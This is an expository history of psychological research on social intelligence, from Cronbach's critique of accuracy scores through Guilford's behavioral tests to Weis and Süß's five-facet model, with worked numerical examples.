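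A popular solution was to let the person being judged supply the answers. He described himself on a questionnaire, and a judge filled in the same questionnaire as she thought he had. The closer her predictions were to his answers, the higher her "empathy" or "social sensitivity" was rated. Lee Cronbach criticized this seemingly objective procedure in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (Cronbach, 1954), a technical report that appeared as a paper in the *Psychological Bulletin* the following year. His critique relied on algebra and used hardly any new data.

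Suppose that Ruth and her manager each predict how two colleagues, Anna and Ben, rated two statements about themselves from 0 to 10.

| | Actual answer | Ruth's prediction | Manager's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: "I enjoy parties" | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Anna: "I worry about deadlines" | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben: "I enjoy parties" | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben: "I worry about deadlines" | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Ruth knows exactly how Anna and Ben differ, but every answer she gives is two points too high. The manager thinks Anna and Ben are the same. If judges are scored by their average squared error, Ruth's error is 4 and the manager's is 2, so he counts as the better judge of people.

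Cronbach showed that this kind of error is always the sum of four parts. Their values in the example are given below, and smaller values are better.

| Cronbach's name | What the judge gets wrong | Ruth | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | the general level of the answers | 4 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | which people give higher answers overall | 0 | 1 |
| Stereotype accuracy | which statements get higher answers from people in general | 0 | 0 |
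| Differential accuracy | how a particular person differs from others on a particular statement | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 |

Only differential accuracy and, on some questionnaires, differential elevation reflect much insight into an individual. Elevation may just be a habit of using one end of the scale. Stereotype accuracy is knowledge of what people are generally like, which is useful but does not show whether the judge can distinguish Anna from Ben.

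Cronbach applied this to a study by Chowdhry and Newcomb, who had asked group members to estimate what percentage of their group would agree with various statements. Leaders estimated more accurately than other members, which looked like evidence that leaders understand their groups. But the score mixed elevation with stereotype accuracy, so the leaders might have scored better only because they used the right range of percentages more often.

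Lorge and Diamond had shown how easily that can happen. Their judges estimated what proportion of people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated .73 with the actual proportions, and the poorest judges' .56. Lorge and Diamond then told the judges how hard a few of the items were. The best judges' correlation rose slightly, to .77, while the poorest judges' rose to .73, matching the best judges' original result. It seems unlikely that learning a few figures had made the poorest judges much more perceptive.

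The algebra had another odd consequence, which is that some real insight can make a judge's score worse. Take a teacher who estimates the IQs of a class. The true scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16, and the estimates correlate .40 with them. If the teacher gets the average right, the mean squared error is

s² + 16² − 2 × .40 × 16 × s

where s is the spread of the estimates. A teacher who gives every child the class average has an error of 256. One who spreads the estimates as widely as the true scores has an error of 307, despite knowing something about the children. The best spread is .40 × 16, or 6.4, which brings the error down to 215. A cautious judge can therefore beat a bolder one with exactly the same insight.

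Cronbach blamed the way psychologists had used operational definitions. They had been content to define empathy as what empathy tests measure, much as Boring had defined intelligence, and then correlate the scores with other variables. Cronbach accepted a procedure as a starting point, but he thought the results could not be interpreted until psychologists found out what went into the score. Mixed scores could also make a consistent judge look inconsistent, because two questionnaires may combine the four parts in different proportions. This might explain some of the disagreement among tests that had puzzled Vernon, though not all of his twenty measures were of this type.

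O'Sullivan recalls Landy telling an audience that Cronbach's critiques had essentially ended research on how people perceive one another by 1960. J. P. Guilford carried on despite the critiques, and O'Sullivan was soon constructing new tests of social intelligence for him.

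## 1965 to 1991: separating understanding people from behaving well with them

### Guilford's thirty social abilities

J. P. Guilford, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, doubted that general intelligence existed. He argued that one genuine zero correlation between two intellectual tests would disprove a factor common to all such tests. He instead proposed many narrow abilities, which he arranged in a scheme called the structure of intellect.

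In *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, Guilford and Hoepfner (1966) define every ability by an operation, a content and a product. The operation is what a person does with information, the content is the kind of information, and the product is the form the information takes.

There are five operations. Cognition is recognising or understanding something, and memory is retaining it. Divergent production is coming up with many different answers, while convergent production is arriving at the one answer that is correct or conventionally accepted as best. Evaluation is judging whether something meets a standard. The four contents are figural (shapes and images), symbolic (letters and numbers as mere signs), semantic (meanings) and behavioral. The six products are units, classes, relations, systems, transformations and implications. Each ability combines one operation, one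 content and one product, which gives 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 possible abilities.

Behavioral content is information, mostly nonverbal, about what people feel, want, think and intend. *Cognitive Behavioural Products of the Structure of Intellect Model* (Chan, 1968) reports that Guilford added it to his model in 1958 on purely hypothetical grounds, to accommodate what Edward Thorndike and others had written about social intelligence. Combining behavioral content with the model's five operations and six products gives 30 social abilities, compared with Thorndike's one.

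Guilford's term "behavioral cognition" is misleading, because someone can use this ability without interacting with anyone, for example by studying a photograph of a face. It belongs to the cognitive facet of social intelligence. Chan equates it with the "understanding" aspect and assigns the "doing" aspect to the two kinds of production.

Guilford used the code CBU for the cell where cognition, behavioral content and units meet. It is the ability to understand a single expression, such as a look on someone's face. To test it, Guilford's team borrowed the format of a vocabulary test, which belongs to the neighbouring cell for semantic units. People taking a vocabulary test match a word to another with the same meaning, and people taking the team's test, called Faces, match a woman's face to the man's face that expresses the same feeling or intention. An item might show a woman with a tight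 smile, and the right answer would be the man who is also being polite under strain, rather than the one with the broad grin.

Guilford's team built most of the social tests by this sort of analogy. This filled the cells efficiently, but Chan notes that the test-makers themselves saw that they might never find abilities with no counterpart elsewhere in the model.

### Six factors of understanding, or one

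Maureen O'Sullivan, Guilford and Richard de Mille published their study of behavioral cognition in 1965. They had constructed 23 tests, which they gave to eleventh-grade students in a battery of 47. Since tests in words had failed to reveal a social ability, they relied on photographs, drawings, cartoons, silhouettes and recorded voices, with as few words as possible. These are some of the tests that Guilford and Hoepfner recommend for the six abilities:

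| Product | Test | What the test-taker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Faces | the man's face that expresses the same thing as a woman's |
| Classes | Expression Grouping | the expression that belongs with a given group |
| Relations | Silhouette Relations | the face that fits one person in a silhouette of two |
| Systems | Missing Pictures | the photograph that completes a story |
| Transformations | Picture Exchange | a replacement photograph that changes the story's meaning |
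| Implications | Cartoon Predictions | the scene that will follow from a cartoon |

The team reported six separate factors, one for each product. O'Sullivan herself later wrote that they had demonstrated "the five hypothesized factors", but this must be a slip, because Guilford and Hoepfner mark all six as demonstrated, Chan lists six, and the 1975 article she cites for the five is called "Six Factors of Behavioral Cognition". There were also six published tests, but the six tests that Chan used cover only four products, leaving out units and relations, and O'Sullivan and Guilford called their 1976 battery the Four Factor Test.

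In 1999 Romney and Pyryt reanalysed the evidence and found one factor where the model predicted six. The number of factors found in the same tests depends partly on the method of analysis. Guilford used orthogonal rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. He also came to use target rotation, which turns the factors as far as possible towards the pattern that the theory predicts.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are three tests for each of six products. Tests of the same product correlate .50, and tests of different products correlate .40. If each product has its own ability, the abilities themselves must correlate .40 ÷ .50, or .80, so students who are good at one will usually be good at the rest.

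An analyst who insists on uncorrelated factors can still reproduce the whole table of correlations with six of them. Each test will load .53 on its own factor and .21 on each of the other five, since

.53² + 5 × .21² ≈ .50 and 2 × .53 × .21 + 4 × .21² ≈ .40

Psychologists often disregard loadings below .30, and by that convention the analyst has found six separate factors. Another analyst who tries a single factor will get loadings of about .64 and predict a correlation of .41 between any two tests, which is within .09 of the actual value in every case. She will report one ability. Two analysts can therefore give opposite descriptions of abilities that overlap heavily but not completely.

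A single factor would count against Guilford's model but support Thorndike's idea, which requires only one ability to understand people, as long as that factor was distinct from academic intelligence. Vernon's judges had not shown such a coherent ability.

O'Sullivan and Guilford reported no substantial correlations between the tests of behavioral cognition and general intellectual ability. Hoepfner, who had worked with Guilford, reported less encouraging results in *The Validity of Tests of Social Intelligence* (1973). Scores on the tests correlated about .50 with grades in various courses at a junior college. He concluded that people with high verbal intelligence didn't need behavioral intelligence to do well on the tests, though some people with lower intelligence also got very high scores.

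So there may have been two ways to do well. One student might work out which cartoon comes next by eliminating the answers that contradict the story, while another might get the same mark by simply seeing that the man in the picture is about to lose his temper.

Chan gave six of the tests to eighth-graders at a school near Montreal and again found evidence of a behavioral dimension, though it was less distinct than among the older students. This offers some reassurance that the original finding wasn't peculiar to one group, but it has no bearing on whether the tests measured anything that mattered outside the testing itself.

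The pictures also limited what the tests could measure. Taft had criticised the use of posed emotions because they are stereotypes, whereas real people express themselves in their own ways. O'Sullivan replied that the stereotyped expression is the basis for the individual one. She had a point, since Ruth could hardly have recognised her colleague's humiliation without some idea of how humiliated people generally look. But he was laughing at the time, so anyone who relied on the standard meaning of a laugh would have misread him.

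The team avoided the word "social" for these abilities because they wanted to study how people understand individuals, as opposed to the average person. Yet test takers knew nothing about the people in the photographs beyond what the pictures showed. A good score therefore reflected knowledge of what such expressions usually mean, which is closer to what Cronbach had called stereotype accuracy than to insight into a particular person.

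The two tests that used recorded voices, Inflections and Sound Meaning, did worse than those that used faces. They had low reliability and did not load significantly on any factor. O'Sullivan's team agreed with Thorndike that a real situation would be the ideal test, but real situations were too expensive because factor analysis needed a very large sample and several tests per factor.

### Tests of producing a response

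Guilford's team turned next to dealing with people. Hendricks (1969), in *Measuring Creative Social Intelligence*, a report written with Guilford and Hoepfner, describes this second area as coping with other persons and assigns it to divergent production. As Weis and Süß summarise them, the six abilities were:

- expressing an inner state so that others recognise it (units)
- creating recognisable categories of behaviour (classes)
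- doing something that bears on what another person is doing (relations)
- keeping up a sequence of interactions with someone (systems)
- altering an expression or a series of them (transformations)
- predicting many possible outcomes of a situation (implications)

Most of the list belongs to the behavioural facet, though predicting outcomes is a matter of understanding. Keeping up an interaction is much closer to what Thorndike meant by managing people than anything in the George Washington test is.

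Tests of divergent production reward variety and quantity, but a foreman whose remark has annoyed a tired worker needs only one reply that will work. A person who thinks of ten replies, nine of them insulting, could outscore someone who thinks of two good ones. Having several options should help if the first one fails, but the foreman also has to choose the right one.

In Guilford's model, the ability to find the best response to another person should fall within the six behavioral cells of convergent production, the operation that leads to the best answer. Those cells are blank in Guilford and Hoepfner's 1966 tables. Guilford and Hoepfner mark six of the 30 social abilities as demonstrated, all in cognition, and six as under investigation, all in divergent production. They give no tests for the remaining 18.

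Most of the tests also required people only to mark an answer sheet or write something down. Hoepfner reports that the team developed four types of performance test that used no paper, pencil or writing, and tried them on 30 people. That is far too few for the kind of factor analysis they had done with the photographs. Weis and Süß found no further in-depth research using these measures of creative social intelligence.

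### "That woman"

Frank Landy, an industrial psychologist, came across this work while preparing a historical lecture on social intelligence for the 2005 convention of the Association for Psychological Science. He had dismissed most of the earlier research as mindless, but he thought the results from Guilford's group might have been a turning point. He couldn't understand why the work had nearly disappeared by the early 1970s, and in the lecture he asked why "that woman", meaning O'Sullivan, had abandoned it.

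O'Sullivan was in the audience and introduced herself when Landy called on her during questions. He asked why the research had stopped, and she said, "I had a life to get on with." She told him afterwards that she had wanted to attend to parts of her life outside academia, and that it had also been challenging to be a junior researcher in the laboratory of a "legend", who came in every other week.

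She gave a fuller answer in print, where she wrote that "no one knew enough." Computers filled buildings, and their programs could handle only 30 variables at a time, while her battery had 47 tests. Video was clumsy and expensive, and good photographic reproduction cost a great deal. Psychologists were also more interested in observable behaviour than in hidden attributes.

This explains why a promising line of research might stop, but not whether it was really promising. O'Sullivan mentions that Cronbach reviewed the work favourably in 1970 and noted that at least one of the factors was clearly unique. This was praise coming from Cronbach, though one distinct factor is far fewer than six.

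Researchers also studied social intelligence under other names. Walker and Foley, reviewing the literature in 1973, found few references to social intelligence itself but plenty of research on role-taking, empathy and interpersonal competence. They called the concept a possible "late bloomer".

### Written tests, interviews and questionnaires

Between 1978 and 1991 several psychologists tried again to separate social from academic intelligence, mostly without Guilford's elaborate theory. Weis and Süß sort these studies by their measures of social intelligence, and whether the studies succeeded depended heavily on the type of measure.

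In 1978, Keating gave people three written tests of social intelligence, including the Chapin Social Insight Test, and three tests of academic intelligence. The social tests correlated no more highly with one another than with the academic tests. Keating also asked each person's peers how socially effective that person was, and the social tests predicted this no better than the academic tests did. This poor prediction is more damaging to the social tests than the overlap alone, because a test that correlates with vocabulary might still be useful if it identified people who get on well with others.

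Replacing words with pictures did not always separate social intelligence from verbal ability. Riggio, Messamer and Throckmorton (1991) gave people the Four Factor Test, a vocabulary test and the Social Skills Inventory, a questionnaire about their own social skills. The Four Factor Test loaded on the same factor as vocabulary, although only one of its subtests is verbal. The questionnaire formed a separate factor, and its correlations with the Four Factor Test were near zero.

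Barnes and Sternberg (1989) had more success with photographs. They showed people pictures of a man and a woman and asked whether the two were a couple or strangers posing together. They also showed pictures of two people at work and asked which was the supervisor. Scores correlated significantly with self-reported social competence but not with academic intelligence. The test also has the advantage of factual answers, unlike Moss's question about the playground caretaker. However, similar nonverbal tests in an earlier study by Sternberg and Smith (1985) separated social from academic intelligence less well.

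Other researchers set out to observe behaviour. Ford and Tisak (1983) interviewed people and rated how effectively they spoke, how appropriately they responded to the questions and how suitable their nonverbal behaviour was, among other things. They also asked the participants and other people to rate the participants' social skill. The social measures correlated more highly with one another than with academic intelligence, and they formed their own factor. Robert Thorndike had looked for this pattern in 1936 but had not found it.

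Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward (1984) had people play a doctor interviewing a patient. Their performance was mostly unrelated to academic intelligence and problem-solving, and some correlations were negative. Weis and Süß think the negative correlations count against calling the ability an intelligence. The role may also have affected the result. For example, a participant who solved problems quickly might have settled on a diagnosis and stopped listening to the patient, and raters would probably mark that down.

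Lawrence Stricker's test was the most revealing because it measured both understanding and behaviour. People watched videotaped scenes of a subordinate talking to a superior. In one part they wrote down what was happening, and Stricker scored their answers for accuracy. In the other they took the superior's place and answered the subordinate aloud, and raters judged how effective the replies were. *Interpersonal Competence, Social Intelligence, and General Ability* (Stricker, 1983) reports results for college students living in fraternities, sororities and dormitories.

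A factor analysis of all the measures produced five factors: general ability, age, sex, halo (a rater's overall impression colouring every rating) and distance from the television set. None of these was social intelligence. The accuracy of the written judgments defined the general ability factor. The effectiveness of the spoken replies did not belong to any factor, and Stricker admitted he could not determine what it measured.

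Stricker and Rock published results for the same test in 1990. Its written judgments correlated .30 with verbal intelligence, while the correlations among the social measures ranged from −.08 to .37. Even the most strongly correlated pair of social measures shared less than 14 per cent of their variation.

Marlowe (1986) relied entirely on self-report. He expected social intelligence to have four dimensions, but his questionnaires produced five factors: prosocial attitudes, social skills, empathy, emotionality and social anxiety. The factors were almost uncorrelated with academic intelligence. But some of them aren't abilities. Prosocial attitudes resemble the social interests that Dewey had separated from social intelligence in 1909, and a socially anxious person may still be very good at handling people.

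| Study | Measure of social intelligence | Separate from academic intelligence? | Agreement with other social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keating | written problems | no | poor |
| Riggio and others | mostly pictures, multiple choice | no | near zero with self-report |
| Barnes and Sternberg | photographs with factual answers | yes | significant with self-report |
| Stricker and Rock | written judgments of video | no | inconsistent |
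| Stricker and Rock | spoken replies to video | apparently | inconsistent |
| Ford and Tisak | rated interview | yes | good |
| Frederiksen and others | rated interview as doctor | mostly, with some negative correlations | not established |
| Marlowe | questionnaires | yes | not established |

Social intelligence looked separate when psychologists observed behaviour or asked people to describe themselves, but much less so when they set written problems. Tests that used pictures gave mixed results.

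### A real ability or an effect of method

The behavioural facet may be a real ability that written tests had missed. According to Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer (1996), a social task resembles an academic one when it is highly structured, its material is new to the person, or the people in it behave unexpectedly. Weis and Süß think verbal tests have all three features. A conversation with a colleague is much less structured, and it is a familiar task for most people.

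But a difference in method can make two closely related abilities look unrelated. Suppose that social ability correlates .60 with academic intelligence, and a good academic test correlates .90 with the intelligence it measures. If a questionnaire correlates only .10 with actual social ability, its expected correlation with the academic test is

.10 × .60 × .90 = .054

or almost nothing. The questionnaire would look admirably distinct from academic intelligence because it hardly measured ability at all. The figure of .10 is not far-fetched, since it is what Murphy and Lilienfeld found between self-ratings and tests of recognising emotions.

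Questionnaires may well measure temperament rather than social intelligence. In a 1986 study of the Social Skills Inventory, Riggio found that people who scored high on social expressivity were outgoing, happy-go-lucky and venturesome, while those who scored high on social sensitivity tended to be shy, tense and apprehensive. If the questionnaires do measure temperament, we would expect their scores to have little relation to vocabulary.

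Written tests can mislead in the opposite direction, because reading skill may raise scores on both social and academic tests. This could partly explain Keating's results, but it can't explain why scores on the Four Factor Test, which uses photographs and cartoons, correlated with vocabulary.

Brown and Anthony (1990) give the clearest sign of how strong such effects can be. They collected ratings of social behaviour and personality from participants and their peers, and measured general intellectual performance. The analysis produced one factor for academic intelligence, one for all the peer ratings and one for all the self-ratings, so the ratings grouped by who had given them. If they had mainly reflected what people were like, self-ratings and peer ratings of social behaviour should have grouped together, separately from the ratings of personality.

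Ford and Tisak's study is harder to explain away. Noise in the interview ratings would have lowered their correlations with the other social measures as well as with academic intelligence, but the social measures still correlated with one another. The raters also looked for effective speaking, which should have favoured people with high verbal intelligence. However, a confident person could impress an interviewer and a friend, and rate themselves highly, without being very skilled at dealing with people. Weis and Süß cite the study in one place as evidence of convergent validity, but say in another that it did not prove convergent validity convincingly.

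Handling a person probably draws on something that written problems leave out, but these studies could not show whether it is a single ability. Each used only one task, either being interviewed, questioning a patient or answering a subordinate, so nobody knew whether the same people would have done well at all three. Thorndike had simply assumed that such skill carries over from one task to another when he supposed that a successful politician would make a good salesman or confidence man.

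## 1987 to 2013: social intelligence as knowledge and as a set of facets

### Cantor and Kihlstrom's fund of knowledge

In 1987 the psychologists Nancy Cantor and John Kihlstrom redefined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. Earlier psychologists had treated it as an ability. "Intelligence" usually means the ability to learn and reason, but it can also mean information, as Kihlstrom and Cantor illustrate with the name of the Central Intelligence Agency, and their definition uses this second sense.

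They divided this fund into declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of general concepts, such as what engineers are like or how people behave at funerals, and memories of particular events, including events in one's own life. Procedural knowledge consists of the rules and skills people use to interpret what happens and act on what they know. Ruth knew that people hate having their accents mocked, and she may have remembered the manager making a similar joke last spring. She needed procedural knowledge to work out why the new colleague was laughing, and would have needed more to find something tactful to say.

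This definition therefore keeps the behavioural facet as know-how. But nearly all the examples of procedural knowledge in *Intelligence, Social* are rules for interpreting people, such as how to decide who is responsible for something or how likeable someone is, and hardly any would have helped Ruth decide what to say next.

The distinction between the two kinds of knowledge came partly from computing. The computer scientist Terry Winograd used it in 1975 to discuss how programs should store knowledge, and the psychologist John Anderson built it into a computer model of human memory in 1976.

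People use their social knowledge on what Cantor and Kihlstrom call life tasks, the problems that matter to them at the time, such as making friends in a new town. People choose some of these tasks, and circumstances impose others. Different tasks require different knowledge, so Cantor and Kihlstrom refused to rank people from low to high. They would ask what Ruth knows about people and what she is trying to do with that knowledge, not how much social intelligence she has. According to *Intelligence, Social*, they hold that only the person living the life can judge whether the knowledge is adequate. By this standard, a hermit who wants to be left alone and manages it has adequate social knowledge.

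This leaves testers with very little to do, because without a common scale there are no scores to correlate, and nobody can show that a test has convergent or discriminant validity. A factory owner still has to choose one foreman from several candidates, even if their life tasks differ, and clinicians have to compare people too. The chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* proposes the knowledge view again, but it also says that measuring social intelligence is important for assessing intellectual disability and autism. A clinician needs a common scale to decide that someone falls well short of other people.

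Some testers borrowed from the theory anyway. Cantor and Kihlstrom had argued that open-ended questions resemble real social problems more than questions with one correct answer. Lee, Day, Meara and Maxwell (2002) therefore asked people to describe either someone in a certain role, such as a friend they liked, or a celebrity shown in a photograph on a screen, such as Oprah Winfrey. Weis and Süß report that the score was the number of different characteristics in the description. An inaccurate description could therefore score highly if it included many characteristics.

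### Interpersonal and emotional intelligence

Howard Gardner had already proposed interpersonal intelligence, the capacity to understand other people and interact with them, in *Frames of Mind* (1983). It was one of his multiple intelligences, alongside intrapersonal intelligence, an accurate understanding of oneself that helps a person direct their own life. Like Thorndike's social intelligence, interpersonal intelligence has both a cognitive and a behavioural facet. Austin and Saklofske (2005), in *Far Too Many Intelligences?*, note that practitioners who follow Gardner assess people with a mixture of portfolios, observation, work samples and self-description. Many schools have accepted this approach, but it doesn't meet the usual standards for psychological measurement, so it can't show whether interpersonal intelligence is a distinct ability.

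*Emotional Intelligence* (Salovey and Mayer, 1990) defined its subject as "a subset of social intelligence". *The Intelligence of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer and Salovey, 1993) described it as the ability to monitor one's own and others' emotions, tell them apart, and use the information to guide thought and action. It was never strictly a subset, because someone who calms down alone after a bad day is managing an emotion without dealing with anybody. In a later test of emotional intelligence, people judge what feelings a landscape expresses, and Weis and Süß find nothing comparable in tests of social intelligence. Emotional intelligence soon attracted far more attention than social intelligence. *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* (Weis, 2008) counts six publications on emotional intelligence between 1990 and 1994 and 1,055 between 2000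 and 2006, and attributes much of the growth to Daniel Goleman's popular book of 1995. *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) refers to what was proposed in 1990 as "a new intelligence".

### Separating abilities from methods

From 1995 Jeanne Day and her colleagues tried to separate abilities from methods with Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design, measuring every trait in several ways. They analysed the results with confirmatory factor analysis, which represents each test score as

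score = a × trait + b × method + error

where a and b are loadings. The researchers specify in advance which trait and which method each test depends on, and then check how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. To find out whether two traits are distinct, they merge them into one and see whether the model fits worse.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that social perception and academic intelligence correlate .50, that every test loads .60 on its trait, and that every test in words also loads .50 on a factor for verbal material. If the method factors are unrelated to the traits and to each other, a verbal test of social perception should correlate with a verbal test of academic intelligence at

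.60 × .50 × .60 + .50 × .50 = .43

but with a nonverbal test of academic intelligence at only .18. A psychologist who used only verbal tests would greatly overestimate how much of the overlap came from the abilities themselves.

Wong, Day, Maxwell and Meara (1995) studied academic intelligence, social perception and actual social behaviour. Their tests of social perception included the George Washington subtest on the mental states behind words, and Expression Grouping from the tests by Guilford's team. For behaviour, they videotaped a first meeting between a man and a woman and had raters judge the participants' words and actions. After the model allowed for the effects of method, social perception correlated .67 with academic intelligence and .54 with how well people handled such encounters. Social perception thus shared about 45 per cent of its variation with academic intelligence and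 29 per cent with behaviour, so the old problem of overlap with academic intelligence remained despite better statistics.

The .54 correlation is still interesting because few studies had connected the two facets so directly. If perceptive people did well at the meeting only because they also had high academic intelligence, academic intelligence would have to correlate about .81 (.54 ÷ .67) with behaviour there. Kang and colleagues give .79 as the highest correlation between any social and any academic construct in this group's studies up to 2000, and that may well be for a different pair of constructs. So something besides academic intelligence probably connected understanding people with dealing with them, though one conversation with a stranger is a narrow sample of behaviour.

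In their second study, Wong and colleagues looked only at the cognitive facet, which they divided into perception, insight and knowledge. In the knowledge tests, people chose the best solution to a social problem and looked for etiquette mistakes in drawings. Knowledge and insight were distinguishable from academic intelligence, but perception and insight were not distinguishable from each other.

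Researchers on academic intelligence distinguish fluid intelligence (dealing with new problems) from crystallised intelligence (using what one has learned). Jones and Day (1997) applied this distinction to social intelligence. To measure the fluid side, they asked people to watch short videos of ambiguous social situations, or read descriptions of them, and list every interpretation they could think of. This "social cognitive flexibility" was separate from academic problem-solving, though positively related to it. They measured the crystallised side as social knowledge, which they could not separate from academic problem-solving.

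The two studies appear to disagree about whether social knowledge is distinct from academic intelligence, but they measured it with different tests. Jones and Day measured social knowledge with tests that Wong and colleagues had used to measure something else, and Weis and Süß later placed the same tests in a third category.

| Subtest | Wong and colleagues | Jones and Day | Weis and Süß |
|---|---|---|---|
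| Expression Grouping (faces) | social perception | social knowledge | social understanding |
| Social Translations (remarks) | social perception | social knowledge | social understanding |

Bridgman's worry about names applies to "social knowledge." Readers told that it is separate from academic intelligence need to know whether the test covered table manners or faces.

Lee, Wong, Day, Maxwell and Thorpe (2000) measured fluid and crystallised abilities in both the social and the academic domain, and could distinguish all four. A model that grouped the two social abilities under a broader social intelligence, and the two academic abilities under a broader academic intelligence, fitted the data. The two broad factors had a statistically significant correlation of .37, but fixing the correlation at zero did not make the fit significantly worse.

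Kang and colleagues prefer the model with zero because it is simpler, and they conclude that what Lee's team measured may not be an intelligence. This reads too much into the result, because data that can't rule out zero may not rule out .37 either. A larger sample might have settled the matter. Psychologists also disagree about whether a new intelligence has to correlate with the established ones. Austin and Saklofske expect it to, but Weis doesn't think this is necessary. The George Washington test had failed because it correlated too strongly with academic intelligence, and on Austin and Saklofske's view a test could also fail by correlating too weakly.

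Kang and colleagues also summarise what happened when researchers merged traits in the models from the studies by Wong's team and by Jones and Day. Merging social traits with one another worked in one case out of six, and merging a social trait with an academic one worked in one case out of four. No model with a single factor for everything fitted. This is good evidence against Wechsler's claim that social intelligence is only general intelligence applied to people, and it also counts against the idea of a single social ability. Weis and Süß add that the performance tests loaded very differently from self-reports and reports by others on the factors they were supposed to share. Because the models already included these reports, researchers had no independent measure left to check the factors.

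### Weis and Süß's five facets

By 2005 psychologists had many tests of social intelligence but had not agreed on which abilities the tests should measure. Susanne Weis and Heinz-Martin Süß, at the University of Magdeburg, sorted the definitions and tests of the previous 85 years by the mental work they require and proposed five cognitive facets. The examples below are invented.

| Facet | What the person does | Example |
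|---|---|---|
| Social understanding | interprets what people say and do in the light of the situation | realises that a laugh is covering embarrassment |
| Social memory | stores and recalls social information that was plainly there | remembers who sat beside the manager |
| Social perception | notices socially relevant information quickly | catches two people exchanging a glance |
| Social creativity | thinks of many different interpretations or solutions | lists six reasons why the colleague might be laughing |
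| Social knowledge | draws on know-how that nobody can teach or recall explicitly | senses how far a joke can go in this company |

Understanding is the central facet, and most earlier tests measure it. Perception was new to theories of social intelligence. Weis and Süß thought Wong and colleagues had failed to separate perception from insight because their perception tests also required interpretation. Weis and Süß therefore proposed to measure only the speed of perception, as ordinary intelligence tests do when they time people finding a symbol on a crowded page.

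Their definition of social knowledge is much narrower than Cantor and Kihlstrom's. It covers only procedural knowledge, because they use a separate category, social memory, for facts and events that people can consciously recall. By this definition, the earlier etiquette tests did not measure social knowledge, since parents routinely teach children table manners.

Weis later moved knowledge out of the core of the model. Schools teach everyone roughly the same arithmetic, but people learn about social life from family, friends and colleagues with different standards, so anyone testing social knowledge would first have to decide whose rules count as correct. Weis still expected knowledge to be related to the other facets and to help predict behaviour.

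The facets excluded social behaviour from the start. In the diagram of the 2005 model, an arrow leads from the cognitive facets to behaviour, which also depends on the demands of the situation, norms, personality, moods, interests, aims and experience. Acting well with people is therefore a result of social intelligence and no longer part of it. According to this model, Ruth may have a great deal of social intelligence and have made her remark because of her mood, her lack of experience or another of these factors.

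That may be right, but the model doesn't account for the possibility that Ruth was calm, experienced and well-meaning, and still bad at comforting people. Lawrence Stricker had tested something close to this when he asked people to answer a subordinate aloud. His results were hard to interpret, but he had shown that psychologists can set a task that requires people to deal with someone as well as they can.

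If behaviour is an outcome, the cognitive facets ought to predict it. Kang and colleagues found only a few studies that had examined whether social tests predict behaviour. In Ford and Tisak's study, the social measures accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in how well people behaved in an interview, and the academic tests accounted for 13 per cent. The social measures included questionnaires and other people's ratings, so this modest advantage is not evidence that a test of understanding would have done better than the academic tests.

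### How the definitions changed

Weis and Süß present their model as a continuation of the classic definitions, but they reworded both. They added an "and" to Thorndike's definition that makes acting wisely look like a separate item. Kang and colleagues changed more, quoting Thorndike as writing "understand others and act wisely in interpersonal relationships", which omits "manage".

Vernon's list began with getting along with people, but Weis and Süß divided it into cognitive and behavioural parts and put the cognitive part first. Weis then sorted the items into a table, placing insight into strangers under reasoning, knowledge of social matters under knowledge, and getting along with others under behaviour. The reworded version omits susceptibility to the group. It also drops Vernon's distinction between passing moods and lasting traits, mentioning only "moods or personality traits".

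The regrouping lets psychologists study half of the definition. Thorndike's "understand and manage" describes one ability, so a test of understanding alone would have been incomplete. Once understanding people and acting wisely are separate parts of the definition, a psychologist can take understanding as the construct and study action later. "Manage" fits the regrouped definition least well, because it means handling people with skill, which is neither a way of processing information nor just a matter of mood and circumstances.

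Sorting the definitions this way is reasonable, and the evidence since 1920 gave psychologists good grounds for treating the facets separately. But they reached this view after decades of disappointing tests. Readers who know only the reworded definitions will think that Thorndike and Vernon started with that view.

### Goals, values and manipulation

Some psychologists objected to treating social intelligence as a purely cognitive ability. Martin Ford argued in 1994 that judging whether a person has acted intelligently requires considering the demands of the situation, social values and the person's own aims. If Ruth's manager told his joke to help everyone relax, it failed. If he wanted the new colleague to resign, it may have worked very well, though most people would still disapprove.

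Eugene Weinstein had written in 1969 that one aspect of social intelligence is the ability to manipulate the responses of others. This is close to Thorndike's "manage", and Thorndike's confidence man would have had this ability. Some evidence also suggests that people use social intelligence for bad purposes as well as good ones. Austin and Saklofske cite a study by Björkqvist, Österman and Kaukiainen (2000) that found social intelligence positively related to both aggressive behaviour and peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. Empathy was more strongly associated with the peaceful ways.

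Weis and Süß reply that an ability is different from the conditions under which people use it. Moods, motivation and the values of a peer group also affect how well people do at intellectual work, so by Ford's reasoning academic intelligence would not be an ability either. Weis develops this into a distinction between potential, which holds across many situations, and behaviour, which is always directed at a goal in a particular situation. Other people judge behaviour by whether it achieves the goal and respects their norms.

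This is a good reply about understanding, because whether the new colleague felt humiliated does not depend on what Ruth wanted or what her company values. It is less convincing as a reason for leaving out behaviour. An academic test gives everyone the same goal, finding the right answer, and a social test could also set a shared goal. A tester could ask each candidate to persuade the same complaining employee, played by an actor, to give the job another month. Values would still matter, because the tester would have to decide whether candidates may lie to the employee, but the candidates' private aims would have much less influence.

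Weinstein's point largely holds despite Weis and Süß's warning against confusing social intelligence with a Machiavellian view of the world. They are right that wanting to manipulate people is an attitude, but being able to do it is a skill that many people with that attitude lack.

### Testing the facets

Weis and Süß's first test of their model covered understanding, memory and knowledge, and used words, pictures and videos. The measures of understanding included the Chapin Social Insight Test, videotaped scenes, and a test of recognising emotions in faces from an emotional intelligence battery. A model with three correlated facets and an extra factor for verbal material fitted the data well. The correlations were .50 between knowledge and understanding, .42 between knowledge and memory, and .45 between understanding and memory. The facets were also separable from academic intelligence.

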